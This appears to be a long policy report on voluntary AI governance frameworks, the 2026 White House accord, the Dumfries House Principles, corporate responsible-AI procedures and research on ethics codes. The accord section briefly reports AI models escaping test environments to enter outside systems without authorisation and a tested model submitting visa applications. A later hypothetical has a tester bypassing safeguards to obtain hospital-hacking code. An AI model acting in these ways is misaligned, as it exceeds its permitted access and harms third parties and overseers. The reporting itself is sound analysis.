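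No company signs NIST's framework, which divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and who is responsible for them, "map" covers the setting in which people will use a system and whom it could hurt, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers deciding what to do about the results. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026) paraphrases the 72 items in these functions and compares them with a private set of controls. One item is to understand, manage and document the legal requirements that apply to AI. Others call for assessments by people who did not build the system, and for a decision on whether its development or deployment should go ahead.

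NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate, so a hospital and a games company could both follow every step of its framework and reach opposite decisions about the same chatbot. That flexibility is sensible in a guide for organisations of every kind, but it means that an outsider who hears that a company follows the framework learns about its paperwork and little about its products. The framework also has some influence through other texts, such as the 2023 commitments, which cite it as an example of a shared standard that companies could develop and adopt.

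The G7 code lists eleven actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Much of it follows the White House list, though it adds safeguards for personal data and intellectual property and calls on organisations to disclose their policies for managing risk. It also states that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. This is close to a prohibition, which the American commitments lack, but each organisation judges for itself which risks are substantial. Since 2025 the OECD has invited companies to answer a common questionnaire about the code and has published their answers. This makes companies easier to compare, but the OECD does not inspect them to verify their answers.

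The Seoul commitments are the only one of the six texts in which companies promised outright to give something up. Each company agreed to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models, before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework had to define the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Researchers call such a promise an if-then commitment.

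The weakness is that each company sets its own threshold. It should take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate", but if it sets the threshold very high, the promise is easy to keep. Companies must also be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society. They must explain how outsiders take part in their assessments "if at all", so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

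### The White House accord of 2026

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities concerns how a company organises itself more than how its models behave. The accord is two pages long, including the signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" in that title means AI, since Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term on the day of the signing. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which a later White House statement lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon joined the 2023 commitments but did not sign this accord.

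Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the accord's text. Each company must have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team must confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator must assess the controls separately. An independent board committee must receive reports from all of these people and ensure that the company acts on them.

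The language about hacking responds to real events. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. In other respects the accord is narrower than the 2023 commitments, as its four points do not mention discrimination, privacy, the labelling of AI-generated content or public reports on each model.

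Large companies control their accounts in much the same way, with finance staff, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. But accountants work to detailed public standards, and shareholders can read their opinion. The accord sets no comparable standards for AI audits, and its four points do not require anyone to publish the results. The auditor also checks only whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection" operate as intended, so a company whose controls were designed to be lax could meet that test and still release a dangerous model.

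Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote two reasons he gave for expecting it to hold: the companies themselves would be at stake if something went wrong, and "they're really going to be policing each other". The first reason is plausible for a disaster that the public hears about. The text gives less support for the second, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices, but the four points give none of them a right to examine another's models or read its audits.

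Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one announced a way to enforce the accord. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of the models, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start". The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, and committed to them whether or not that happens. That commitment is firmer than the 2023 text, in which the companies only stated how long they intended their promises to last.

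The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the White House published deadlines that its AI task force had agreed with the six companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

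The deadlines are the easiest part of the accord to check, because whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31 is a yes-or-no question. But the auditor need not have examined anything by then, and Stan points out that there is no deadline for finishing the work. The internal standards could be strict or trivial. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines "binding", which is too strong a word given that, as LaCasse adds, nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses one.

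Some of what the accord asks for would have happened anyway. OpenAI's board has had a safety committee since 2024, and several signatories already let outside evaluators test their models. The accord could add more at a company that has fewer of these safeguards or was planning to cut them. Whether it constrains OpenAI will depend on details such as what the new auditor is allowed to see.

Two other American initiatives overlap with the accord. In August 2026, the White House and leading developers agreed on a separate voluntary framework for frontier models, but the government kept its contents private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*), so outsiders cannot judge whether companies comply. In October, the task force told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A State Department spokesman told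 Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*) that the task force acted after a model Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications.

### Who counts as an independent assessor?

The accord requires an independent assessment but does not specify who is qualified to carry it out, what counts as independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An assessor might help a developer design its safety controls and then certify them. It might also accept a narrow assignment that leaves out the main dangers, and customers could mistake a favourable report for a judgement on the whole system.

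Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assessments. Her remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, independent review of assessors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. These would bring business to firms like hers and could disadvantage small research groups that understand models well but have never audited anything. She acknowledges that the work needs technical evaluators as well as people trained in assurance, and that high costs could shut out smaller developers. Her commercial interest is a good reason to be careful about the remedies, but it doesn't weaken her criticism, since anyone can check that the four points don't define "independent".

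The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more favourable. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the document "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard of self-regulation, but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. There is a reasonable case for leaving the definition of independence open for now. Few people have much experience of auditing frontier models, and a fixed list of qualifications could favour established accounting methods over better ones that researchers are still developing. The companies have promised to meet and write standards, so they could define independence themselves, but they would then be choosing the rules for their own auditors.

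Others think that better audits would not be enough. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the competitive race would reduce the harm. This objection applies to any voluntary framework, however well drafted.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III met AI leaders in September 2026 at Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, and urged them to keep the technology under human control. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, recounts how the Ditchley Foundation, which organises discussions on international affairs, then developed a text in confidential talks with participants. Its ten headings, as listed in Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), run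 roughly as follows:

1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Prudence at the frontier is common sense.
3. AI must serve human beings and the environment.
4. Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable.
5. Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate.
6. The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital.
7. AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design.
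8. The benefits of AI and its burdens should be shared fairly.
9. AI can and should expand opportunities for fulfilling work that contributes to human dignity.
10. AI can and should bring more of the benefits of education to young and disadvantaged people.

No heading mentions a developer. The subject is usually AI itself, so the headings, like the phrase "responsible AI", leave open who has to act. The first heading is a claim about the technology's value and creates no duty for anyone.

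Thesis9, citing Politico, reports that each principle has a set of "practical implications". These are more useful than the headings. One is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions in areas such as health, justice, education and security. An outsider could check this, for example by finding out whether a patient can reach someone with the power to reconsider a computer's decision to refuse treatment. But the hospital would normally have to provide the appeal, and the company that built the model might have no part in it.

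Press accounts disagree about whether any company signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the principles list no signatories. The publisher's account is consistent with Faisal's. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) refers to "participants" from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies, but names no signatories. In *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026), the King's Foundation, the charity based at Dumfries House, likewise thanks those who attended and contributed.

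The companies therefore helped write the principles, and at least one has publicly welcomed them, but they do not appear to have signed anything. An employee can contribute to a text without committing the employer to follow it. If Amazon later did something the principles discourage, campaigners could embarrass it by pointing out that its employees had taken part, but they would have no signed commitment to cite.

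The Ditchley Foundation states that the aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system", so it is a little unfair to fault the text for not providing for inspectors. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, values the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about how people want to live, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). General values can guide a company through a dilemma that existing rules don't cover, but someone still has to put them into practice. John Lazar, the president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, said some of that work would be deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring the system, and being able to intervene when something goes wrong. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the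 BBC that companies cannot go on acting as if they alone decide what happens, Thesis9 notes.

### A serious flaw a week before launch

Suppose a developer has joined every agreement it can and says it follows the other texts too. It plans to launch a model that outperforms everything on the market on 14 December 2026. On 7 December, an outside tester finds a simple way to bypass the model's safeguards and get it to write working code for breaking into hospital networks. The fix will take six weeks, and a competitor is about to launch a similar product.

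The developer can launch on Monday without breaking the 2023 commitments. It has already kept its promise to have the model tested. If it launches, it must publish a report that includes the test results, though it may withhold details that would be irresponsible to disclose. It should also be working towards sharing what it knows about such risks with governments and other companies.

The accord adds people who must know about the flaw. The internal team has to ensure that the company fixes it, and the board committee has to receive a report, but the four points do not require the fix to come before the launch. On 14 December the developer would still have until the end of the month to form the team and hire the auditor. A later audit might also be favourable, since the testing did find the problem. Desai also imagines the developer disputing the finding and pressing the tester to narrow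 the inquiry, in which case the tester would have only the word "independent" to rely on. The task force's instruction to report incidents would not clearly apply either, because nobody has yet attacked a hospital.

Under the NIST framework, managers would estimate the remaining danger, compare it with the company's own tolerance for risk, and record whether they decided to go ahead. NIST advises stopping when severe harm is imminent or a risk is catastrophic. A cautious company would probably wait, but a reckless one could set its tolerance high, document everything and launch. The G7 code points more clearly towards delay, because a tool for attacking hospitals looks like a substantial risk to safety. The developer would still decide whether the risk was substantial, and any account it gave the OECD would come later, in a questionnaire.

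Under the Seoul commitments, what the developer must do depends on its own safety framework. If help with attacks on hospitals exceeds the framework's risk threshold and the developer cannot bring the risk back below it, the developer has promised not to launch. Removing the model's coding functions or releasing it only to a few trusted customers might reduce the risk enough to allow a launch. If the threshold covers only attacks that cause mass casualties, the company may conclude that the flaw falls below it and launch as planned. The Dumfries House Principles support waiting, based on prudence and safety by design, but they do not specify any step the developer must take.

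If the tester had instead found that the model consistently marks down job applicants from one ethnic group, the 2023 texts would help those applicants more than the accord would. The NIST framework and the G7 code both cover harmful bias, and the 2023 commitments would require the developer to discuss it in its public report. The Seoul thresholds for severe risk would probably not apply, and the accord's list of cyber, biological and chemical dangers would be of little use.

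## How do principles become work inside companies?

Voluntary frameworks leave most of the difficult decisions to the developer, so a promise of fairness or safety affects a product only if the developer's staff act on it. Companies try to ensure that they do through internal rules, forms, tests and reviews. These can keep a bad product off the market only if someone has the authority to stop a launch and is willing to use it.

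### From a rule to a release at Microsoft

Microsoft describes its procedure at length in its latest transparency report. The account is the company's own, and the company chose the examples.

Microsoft's procedure starts with the Responsible AI Standard, a set of internal requirements that the company introduced in 2019 and has just rewritten with the help of more than 80 employees. Some requirements apply to every model, platform or application, while others apply only in certain situations, such as when an AI agent carries out tasks for a user. For example, a new policy on sensitive interactions requires teams to use techniques that stop a chatbot from behaving like a human and to set boundaries against emotional entanglement. Engineers can act on a specific rule like this more easily than on a principle such as "safety".

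The Standard bars Microsoft from deploying another company's AI application for any purpose on Microsoft's restricted list. A Responsible AI Council, led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, meets quarterly to oversee the programme. Its members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and the rest of the business. They are presumably senior enough to stop almost any product, but many of them are also responsible for releasing products.

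A team with a new generative AI product first answers a few factual questions, and software then assigns the requirements that apply. The team also has to assess the product's likely effects. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of Microsoft's published template for this assessment, which sets out several fairness goals. For each goal, the team lists the people affected, chooses which demographic groups to prioritise and explains how the product might affect them. If the team thinks a goal does not apply, it enters "N/A". The main check at this stage is therefore the team's own judgement, though Microsoft has added quality controls on how teams classify their products.

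Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI carries out a further review of products the company calls "Sensitive Uses". These include any system that could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using a person's health records, went through this review. The reviewers and the product team worried that it might rely on poor sources or answer without knowing enough. For example, a user who mentions calf pain may not think to mention a recent long flight, which could point to something more serious. The team made the product ask follow-up questions and draw on sources that meet a published standard of credibility.

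The office has handled more than 1,900 such cases since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. It can delay a product by asking for more safeguards. Microsoft does not say whether the office can refuse a product that a business division wants to release, or how many products the reviews have delayed or ended. The number of refusals would be a much better measure of the office's authority than the number of reviews.

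Testing goes on alongside these reviews. When Microsoft tested its image generator MAI-Image-1 without safeguards, the model produced some harmful pictures. The team added filters, attacked the system with its own hostile prompts, and then ran a public benchmark. In a last round, the team found that the model sometimes drew children when the prompt hadn't mentioned them, such as "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter stricter, knowing that it would also block some harmless pictures. A company that feared a scandal might have accepted that drawback without any principles. Poor test results can also stop a release. The team behind a customer-service agent on Microsoft's website halts deployment if the agent fails automated checks, but the people who run those checks also want to deploy the agent.

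Each product also needs documentation, such as a "card" that explains what it is for and where it fails. Californian and European rules now call for some of these documents, so company lawyers have a strong reason to hold up a release that lacks them. Assessment teams looked at the image models' test results and safeguards at each release checkpoint. Microsoft does not name the person who gives final approval. It often releases products in stages. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, went to an early-access programme in March 2026 and to customers generally in June. Staged release limits the damage from a mistake, but software companies have long used it for ordinary commercial reasons.

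Monitoring continues after release. Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 reports in 2025 and escalated more than 600 of them to full AI safety or security cases. In one case, outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the customer's audit log. Microsoft searched 90 million log entries, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it. Staff can pause or reverse some staged releases, so they can act on problems that earlier reviewers missed.

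### How many companies have such procedures?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data on AI, includes the newest large survey of company practice. Stanford and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders in many countries, but not China. The share of organisations without any responsible AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. The average maturity score rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-point scale, where 2 means a company is still integrating its practices and 3 means everything necessary is in place.

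Staff in dedicated AI governance roles had the main responsibility for governing AI in 17% of organisations, up from 14%. Stanford HAI's summary describes this as 17% growth in the roles themselves, which the underlying figures do not show. Information security departments still had this responsibility most often, in 21% of organisations. The obstacles respondents cited included gaps in knowledge and training (59%) and tight budgets (48%). Only 14% cited a lack of support from executives, though many of the respondents may have been executives.

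Two less prominent results are better evidence of whether policies constrain companies. First, 16% of respondents said their policies had slowed products' path to market, while 19% said their policies had sped it up. A delay is a sign that a policy has affected a decision, though a policy that delays nothing may still be useful. Second, as more companies adopted policies, the share working to reduce risks to equity and fairness fell from 29% to 22%, while the share tackling inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71%. Companies seem to be putting more effort into problems that also make a product worse for the paying customer.

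All of this is self-reported. A manager can say reliably whether a policy exists, less reliably whether staff follow it, and hardly at all whether it changed what the company would have done. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) surveyed people in charge of AI strategy at 418 Australian organisations, asking about their confidence and, separately, about specific practices. In the survey, 58% were confident in their human oversight of AI, but only 23% reported having fully implemented it, according to Fifth Quadrant's *Turning responsible AI into practice*. Both figures are respondents' own accounts, so even the lower one may be too high.

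### What staff tell researchers

Researchers who interview staff get closer to daily practice. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published from 2019 to August 2025. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants each. Twenty-eight used surveys and 26 used workshops, and some combined methods. Only three observed people at work, through contextual inquiry, and only two ran controlled experiments.

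The evidence therefore consists mostly of what people say about their work, and it comes mainly from Western countries. Deng and colleagues count 130 studies with participants from the United States, although they elsewhere put the American share at about 38%. Only nine studies included anyone from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, whose tools appear in the literature, and all nine have written studies of the kind they were reviewing. This gives them some interest in reporting progress, but their review is not flattering.

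Developers have become more aware of responsible AI principles. Before about 2022, many told interviewers that fairness or explainability had nothing to do with their work. Later participants usually recognised both as important. Because most studies had different participants, part of this change could come from whom the researchers recruited, especially as companies created more responsible AI jobs. However, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they too saw a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

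The work has also become more routine. In the early studies, a developer might discover a bias by chance or raise it in what one paper called "water cooler conversations". Some companies told staff mainly to react to public scandals. Since 2023, more practitioners have described regular fairness tests, often with free toolkits from Microsoft, IBM or Google. Some companies now judge staff partly on the quality of their documentation, which employees typically used to write on their own initiative.

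But more than 120 of the studies found that even people assigned to this work often lacked the necessary training. Toolkits can make the problem worse. Some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what any of them meant, then picked results to argue that their model was fair. Others tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex. This seldom works, because a model can often infer sex from other information, such as a job title or shopping history.

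More than 120 studies also reported weak support from the organisation. Responsible AI teams were understaffed and had to fit their tests into product teams' schedules, so their checks were superficial. Leaders resisted safeguards that would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups struggled most. Over 100 studies found that guidance was too abstract for the task at hand. A fairness toolkit built for loan decisions, for example, is little help to someone testing whether a chatbot manipulates lonely users.

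Staff who won support from their leaders tended to appeal to customer demand, the company's reputation, or current and future regulation. If these arguments are what persuade leaders, the company's principles may matter less than outside pressure. Few of the studies examined generative AI, so the findings may not apply to frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Deng and colleagues call for research inside those companies.

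### When staff think the rules do not apply

Most of these studies rely on volunteers, who are likely to care about the subject already. To learn about everyone else, Nahar and colleagues spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that was trying to introduce responsible AI throughout its work. They also interviewed two members of its governance team and three data scientists. They could not record anything, so they relied on more than 50 pages of notes.

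The governance team had done much of what researchers recommend. It had written templates and training modules and coached staff one by one, but the effect was small. A data scientist filling in a design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation and completed only the part on data sources, which helped with the task at hand. One developer said she would use the assessment forms only if the organisation required it. Another team filled them in after the work was finished, to show clients that it had complied. Responsible AI came up once, in passing, in the project meetings that the governance team attended.

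When asked about possible concerns, another data scientist immediately told the researchers that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". Nahar and colleagues suspect that press coverage has taught people to think of harm mainly as racial or gender bias, so a project that involves neither seems safe. Their guess fits an "N/A" answer fairly well, but client deadlines are a simpler explanation. Nobody in the governance team seems to have been able to delay a project over an empty form, so the data scientists could leave it empty without consequences.

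To make the risks more vivid, the team then built software that writes short, surprising stories about harm from a user's own product. In one, a maintenance program keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because few people use it, until the lift breaks down with a disabled employee inside. In a test with 29 practitioners, people who saw such stories spent about ten times as long looking for harms as people who saw ordinary ones, and they identified more kinds of harm. The test measured attention to harms but did not require anyone to change a product or miss a deadline. The software also selects the most severe stories, which could draw staff towards dramatic harms and away from likely ones.

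Even committed staff can miss an ethical problem that looks technical. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems against human trafficking, a field where almost everyone believes in the cause. Some of these systems search online advertisements for signs of trafficking, but the same signs appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. Choosing which signs to use therefore helps decide whom the police will suspect, though it may look like a question about data. Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that professional background affects which ethical concerns people notice and which they narrow or put off. A police analyst and a survivors' charity could sincerely follow the same principles and still build different systems.

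### The risk of speaking up

Employees who notice a problem can do little about it if they have no power. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because the workers had to win support one team at a time. Do-Ngoc and Carmel add that such staff are often only partly connected to the company's main decisions.

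The workers described three obstacles: their companies prioritised launches, measured success with numbers that ethics work rarely produces, and reorganised so often that workers kept losing useful contacts. As a result, a worker who objected to a product usually did so at personal risk, and those from marginalised backgrounds risked more. Without a review board to spread responsibility for a delay across the institution, everyone knows which colleague held up the launch.

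Ordinary engineers have similar difficulties. In *It's about power*, Widder and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns, which ranged from simple bugs to military uses. Company incentives and insecure personal circumstances limited what they could do about these concerns. An engineer whose visa depends on the employer may not be able to refuse a task that someone with savings and several job offers could.

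Companies can lower this risk. Microsoft has updated its whistleblowing policy to cover AI, though it does not report how many employees have used it or what happened to them. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to agree in writing not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Chief executive Sam Altman apologised, and the company dropped the terms.

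### Why companies cut or moved their ethics teams

A team's standing is clearest from what happens to it when it becomes inconvenient or expensive. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have all closed or broken up ethics or safety teams, and all four said the work would continue.

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left after managers objected to a paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her. Google said that it had accepted her resignation and that the paper ignored relevant research. Two months later it dismissed the other co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, for moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. In early 2024, Wired reported that Google had split up the group that reviewed new products against its AI Principles. Google said the change would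 strengthen that work.

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's principles. It had about 30 members in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 left seven. According to the newsletter Platformer, an executive explained at the time that Kevin Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft laid off the rest of the team in early 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The company pointed out that its Office of Responsible AI remained and that it had increased the number of people doing such work across the company. Scott, one of the executives said to have been pressing for speed, now helps lead the council that oversees the office.

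Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in 2022 and its Responsible AI team in November 2023. It moved most of the second team's members to generative AI work and said they would continue to support responsible development there. In May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The company said it was integrating the work into its wider research. Jan Leike, who co-led the team and had just resigned, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power.

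The companies' explanation has some merit, since a central ethics team can be easy to ignore, and specialists who sit with the engineers may hear about a problem months earlier. The studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed often recommend building this work into normal development. But a specialist who moves into a product team usually reports to a manager who wants the product to launch, and may find it harder to object. The move also makes it difficult for outsiders to tell whether the work has continued, because there is no longer a central team whose staff and budget they could track.

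Microsoft's experience shows that a company can close one team and still continue its reviews. Nearly a quarter of the sensitive cases its Office of Responsible AI has handled since 2019 came in the year to June 2026, well after the layoffs. Part of that increase must come from Microsoft selling more AI products. The team it closed had advised designers while they were still deciding what to build, whereas a review before release comes after the company has spent money building the product.

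## Does a code of ethics change what individual developers decide?

Experiments are better than interviews for testing whether a code of ethics changes decisions, because researchers can show the code to randomly chosen developers and compare their decisions with those of the rest. Interviews can show that a developer ignored a principle, but not what that developer would have done without it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) reported an early experiment of this kind in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, and later writers on AI ethics have relied on it.

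The code comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, and covers computing in general. ACM intends it as a basis for ethical decisions, and the researchers wanted to know whether it works as one.

### Eleven dilemmas

The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text.

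Everyone then responded to the same 11 scenarios by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". Most scenarios came from real dilemmas that programmers had posted on an online forum. The researchers favoured scenarios that had divided people in a pilot, since a code has little to add when the answer is obvious. They also kept two that resembled news stories. In one, a developer could take company data home, as an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo had done with its code. The other was similar to the case of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software cut emissions only when it detected an inspection.

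The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. The answers to the Volkswagen scenario were:

| Group | Would build the test-evading software | Unsure | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students shown the code (29) | 5 (17%) | 1 (3%) | 23 (79%) |
| Students not shown it (34) | 7 (21%) | 3 (9%) | 24 (71%) |
| Professionals shown the code (49) | 21 (43%) | 1 (2%) | 27 (55%) |
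| Professionals not shown it (56) | 21 (38%) | 3 (5%) | 32 (57%) |

Professionals who saw the code were slightly more willing to build the software than those who did not. Inattention does not explain the students' results, because the researchers tracked their reading and found the same result after excluding two students who had barely looked at the material. They did not track the professionals' reading.

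### What the experiment could have detected

A small experiment can easily miss a real effect. By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, and they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a question with two answers, the smallest difference that meets both standards is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84) × √[0.5 × 0.5 × (1/49 + 1/56)] ≈ 2.80 × 0.098 ≈ 0.27

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. The two 0.5s come from assuming that opinion is evenly split, which is when chance differences between groups are largest, and 49 and 56 are the numbers of professionals in the two groups. The experiment could therefore reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more, such as a fall from 50% to 23% in the share who would build the software. For the smaller student groups, the minimum is about 35 points.

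Even these figures are generous, because testing 11 scenarios will probably produce some false positives, and the researchers applied a stricter standard of significance to account for this. If the code affected only one scenario, the difference among professionals would have had to be about 36 points to meet that standard.

Few people would expect a code of ethics to change so many decisions. An effect of 10 percentage points would still be worthwhile, since it would mean 100 better decisions for every 1,000 developers who faced the dilemma. The experiment had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect of that size, and would have needed about 390 people in each group to detect it reliably.

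The code could therefore have helped, had no effect or even done harm. In the Volkswagen scenario, the margin of error for professionals ranges from the code reducing their willingness to build the software by 13 points to increasing it by 24. The largest gap among professionals was in a scenario about intellectual property, where 71% of those shown the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of the others. That gap would have been statistically significant if it were the only one tested, but with 11 scenarios and two sets of participants, about one such gap should appear by chance.

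Some scenarios also left little room for improvement. In the Waymo scenario, only 11% of professionals without the code would have taken the data home.

McNamara and colleagues found "no evidence" that the code influences decisions, but acknowledged that a larger sample might have produced significant results. Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022) go further in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*. They cite the experiment and several other studies to support the idea that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions, and they argue for regulation. Their better argument for regulation is that doctors can lose their medical licences for misconduct, whereas most programmers have no licence.

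### A comparison between two ethical messages

The researchers told both groups that their new employer had strong ethical standards, but showed the code to only one. The experiment therefore tested whether the ACM code adds anything to a general statement of values. If that one sentence made people more careful, both groups would have improved and the comparison would not show it. Also, 39 of the 105 professionals already knew that ACM had a code.

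The comparison still suggests that employers who already tell their staff to act ethically should not expect a dramatic change from circulating a longer document. It does not show what would happen if they stopped mentioning ethics altogether.

The questionnaire also measured what people said they would do. The participants had no manager waiting for the software and no bonus at stake. Those pressures could make a code matter less, but they could also make it matter more, since an employee who wants to refuse an order can point to a written rule.

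In a more encouraging side finding, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the questionnaire had chosen to build the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the 44 (27%) who did not mention it. The difference was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that developers may decide better when they can connect a choice with a notorious case.

But knowledge of the Volkswagen scandal was not randomly assigned, and the students who remembered it may have followed the news more closely or already cared more about pollution. Familiar scandals can also become less effective. Nahar and colleagues, who built software that generates surprising stories about harm, argue that a steady stream of headlines about biased algorithms has desensitised many practitioners, especially when the cases seem remote from their own work. The Volkswagen story, however, closely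 matched the decision the students faced.

### Codes in business and a compulsory procedure

Research on business ethics is more favourable to codes than Corrêa and colleagues suggest. McNamara and colleagues list six studies that found fewer unethical decisions where a code was present, including a laboratory experiment from 1979. They also list two that found no significant effect, including one by Margaret Anne Cleek and Sherry Lynn Leonard that they used as the model for their own study. This tally does not show how large the effects were, and journals tend to prefer positive results. Codes may work better when they plainly forbid an act than when they ask people to weigh competing values, as many AI principles do.

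A procedure may work better than a written code. In *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, Vakkuri and Kemell (2019) followed five teams of Finnish students who spent ten weeks designing futuristic products. The course required them to use RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method from business ethics for working through a dilemma and recording the reasons for a decision.

The students disliked the requirement. One team called it "a burden" and said they remembered it only after they had designed something. Even so, it prompted them to discuss who might be harmed. A team that worried about misuse of its vehicle decided to register each one to its owner biometrically so that nobody else could use it. The teams also left a written record of their decisions. They did not work out who would be accountable if a product hurt someone, and some passed that responsibility to the user.

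Vakkuri and Kemell conclude that the nine-step procedure made the students more responsible even though they used it unwillingly, and that their commitment would end when the pressure ended. The evidence for both conclusions is thin, because there was no comparison group and the data came from group interviews after the course. The researchers say that another method might have worked just as well. The teams found ordinary group discussion more useful than the procedure, and sometimes fitted their conclusions into it afterwards. No team wanted to keep using it, but nobody checked how the students behaved in later projects.

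### Reminders, warnings and toolkits

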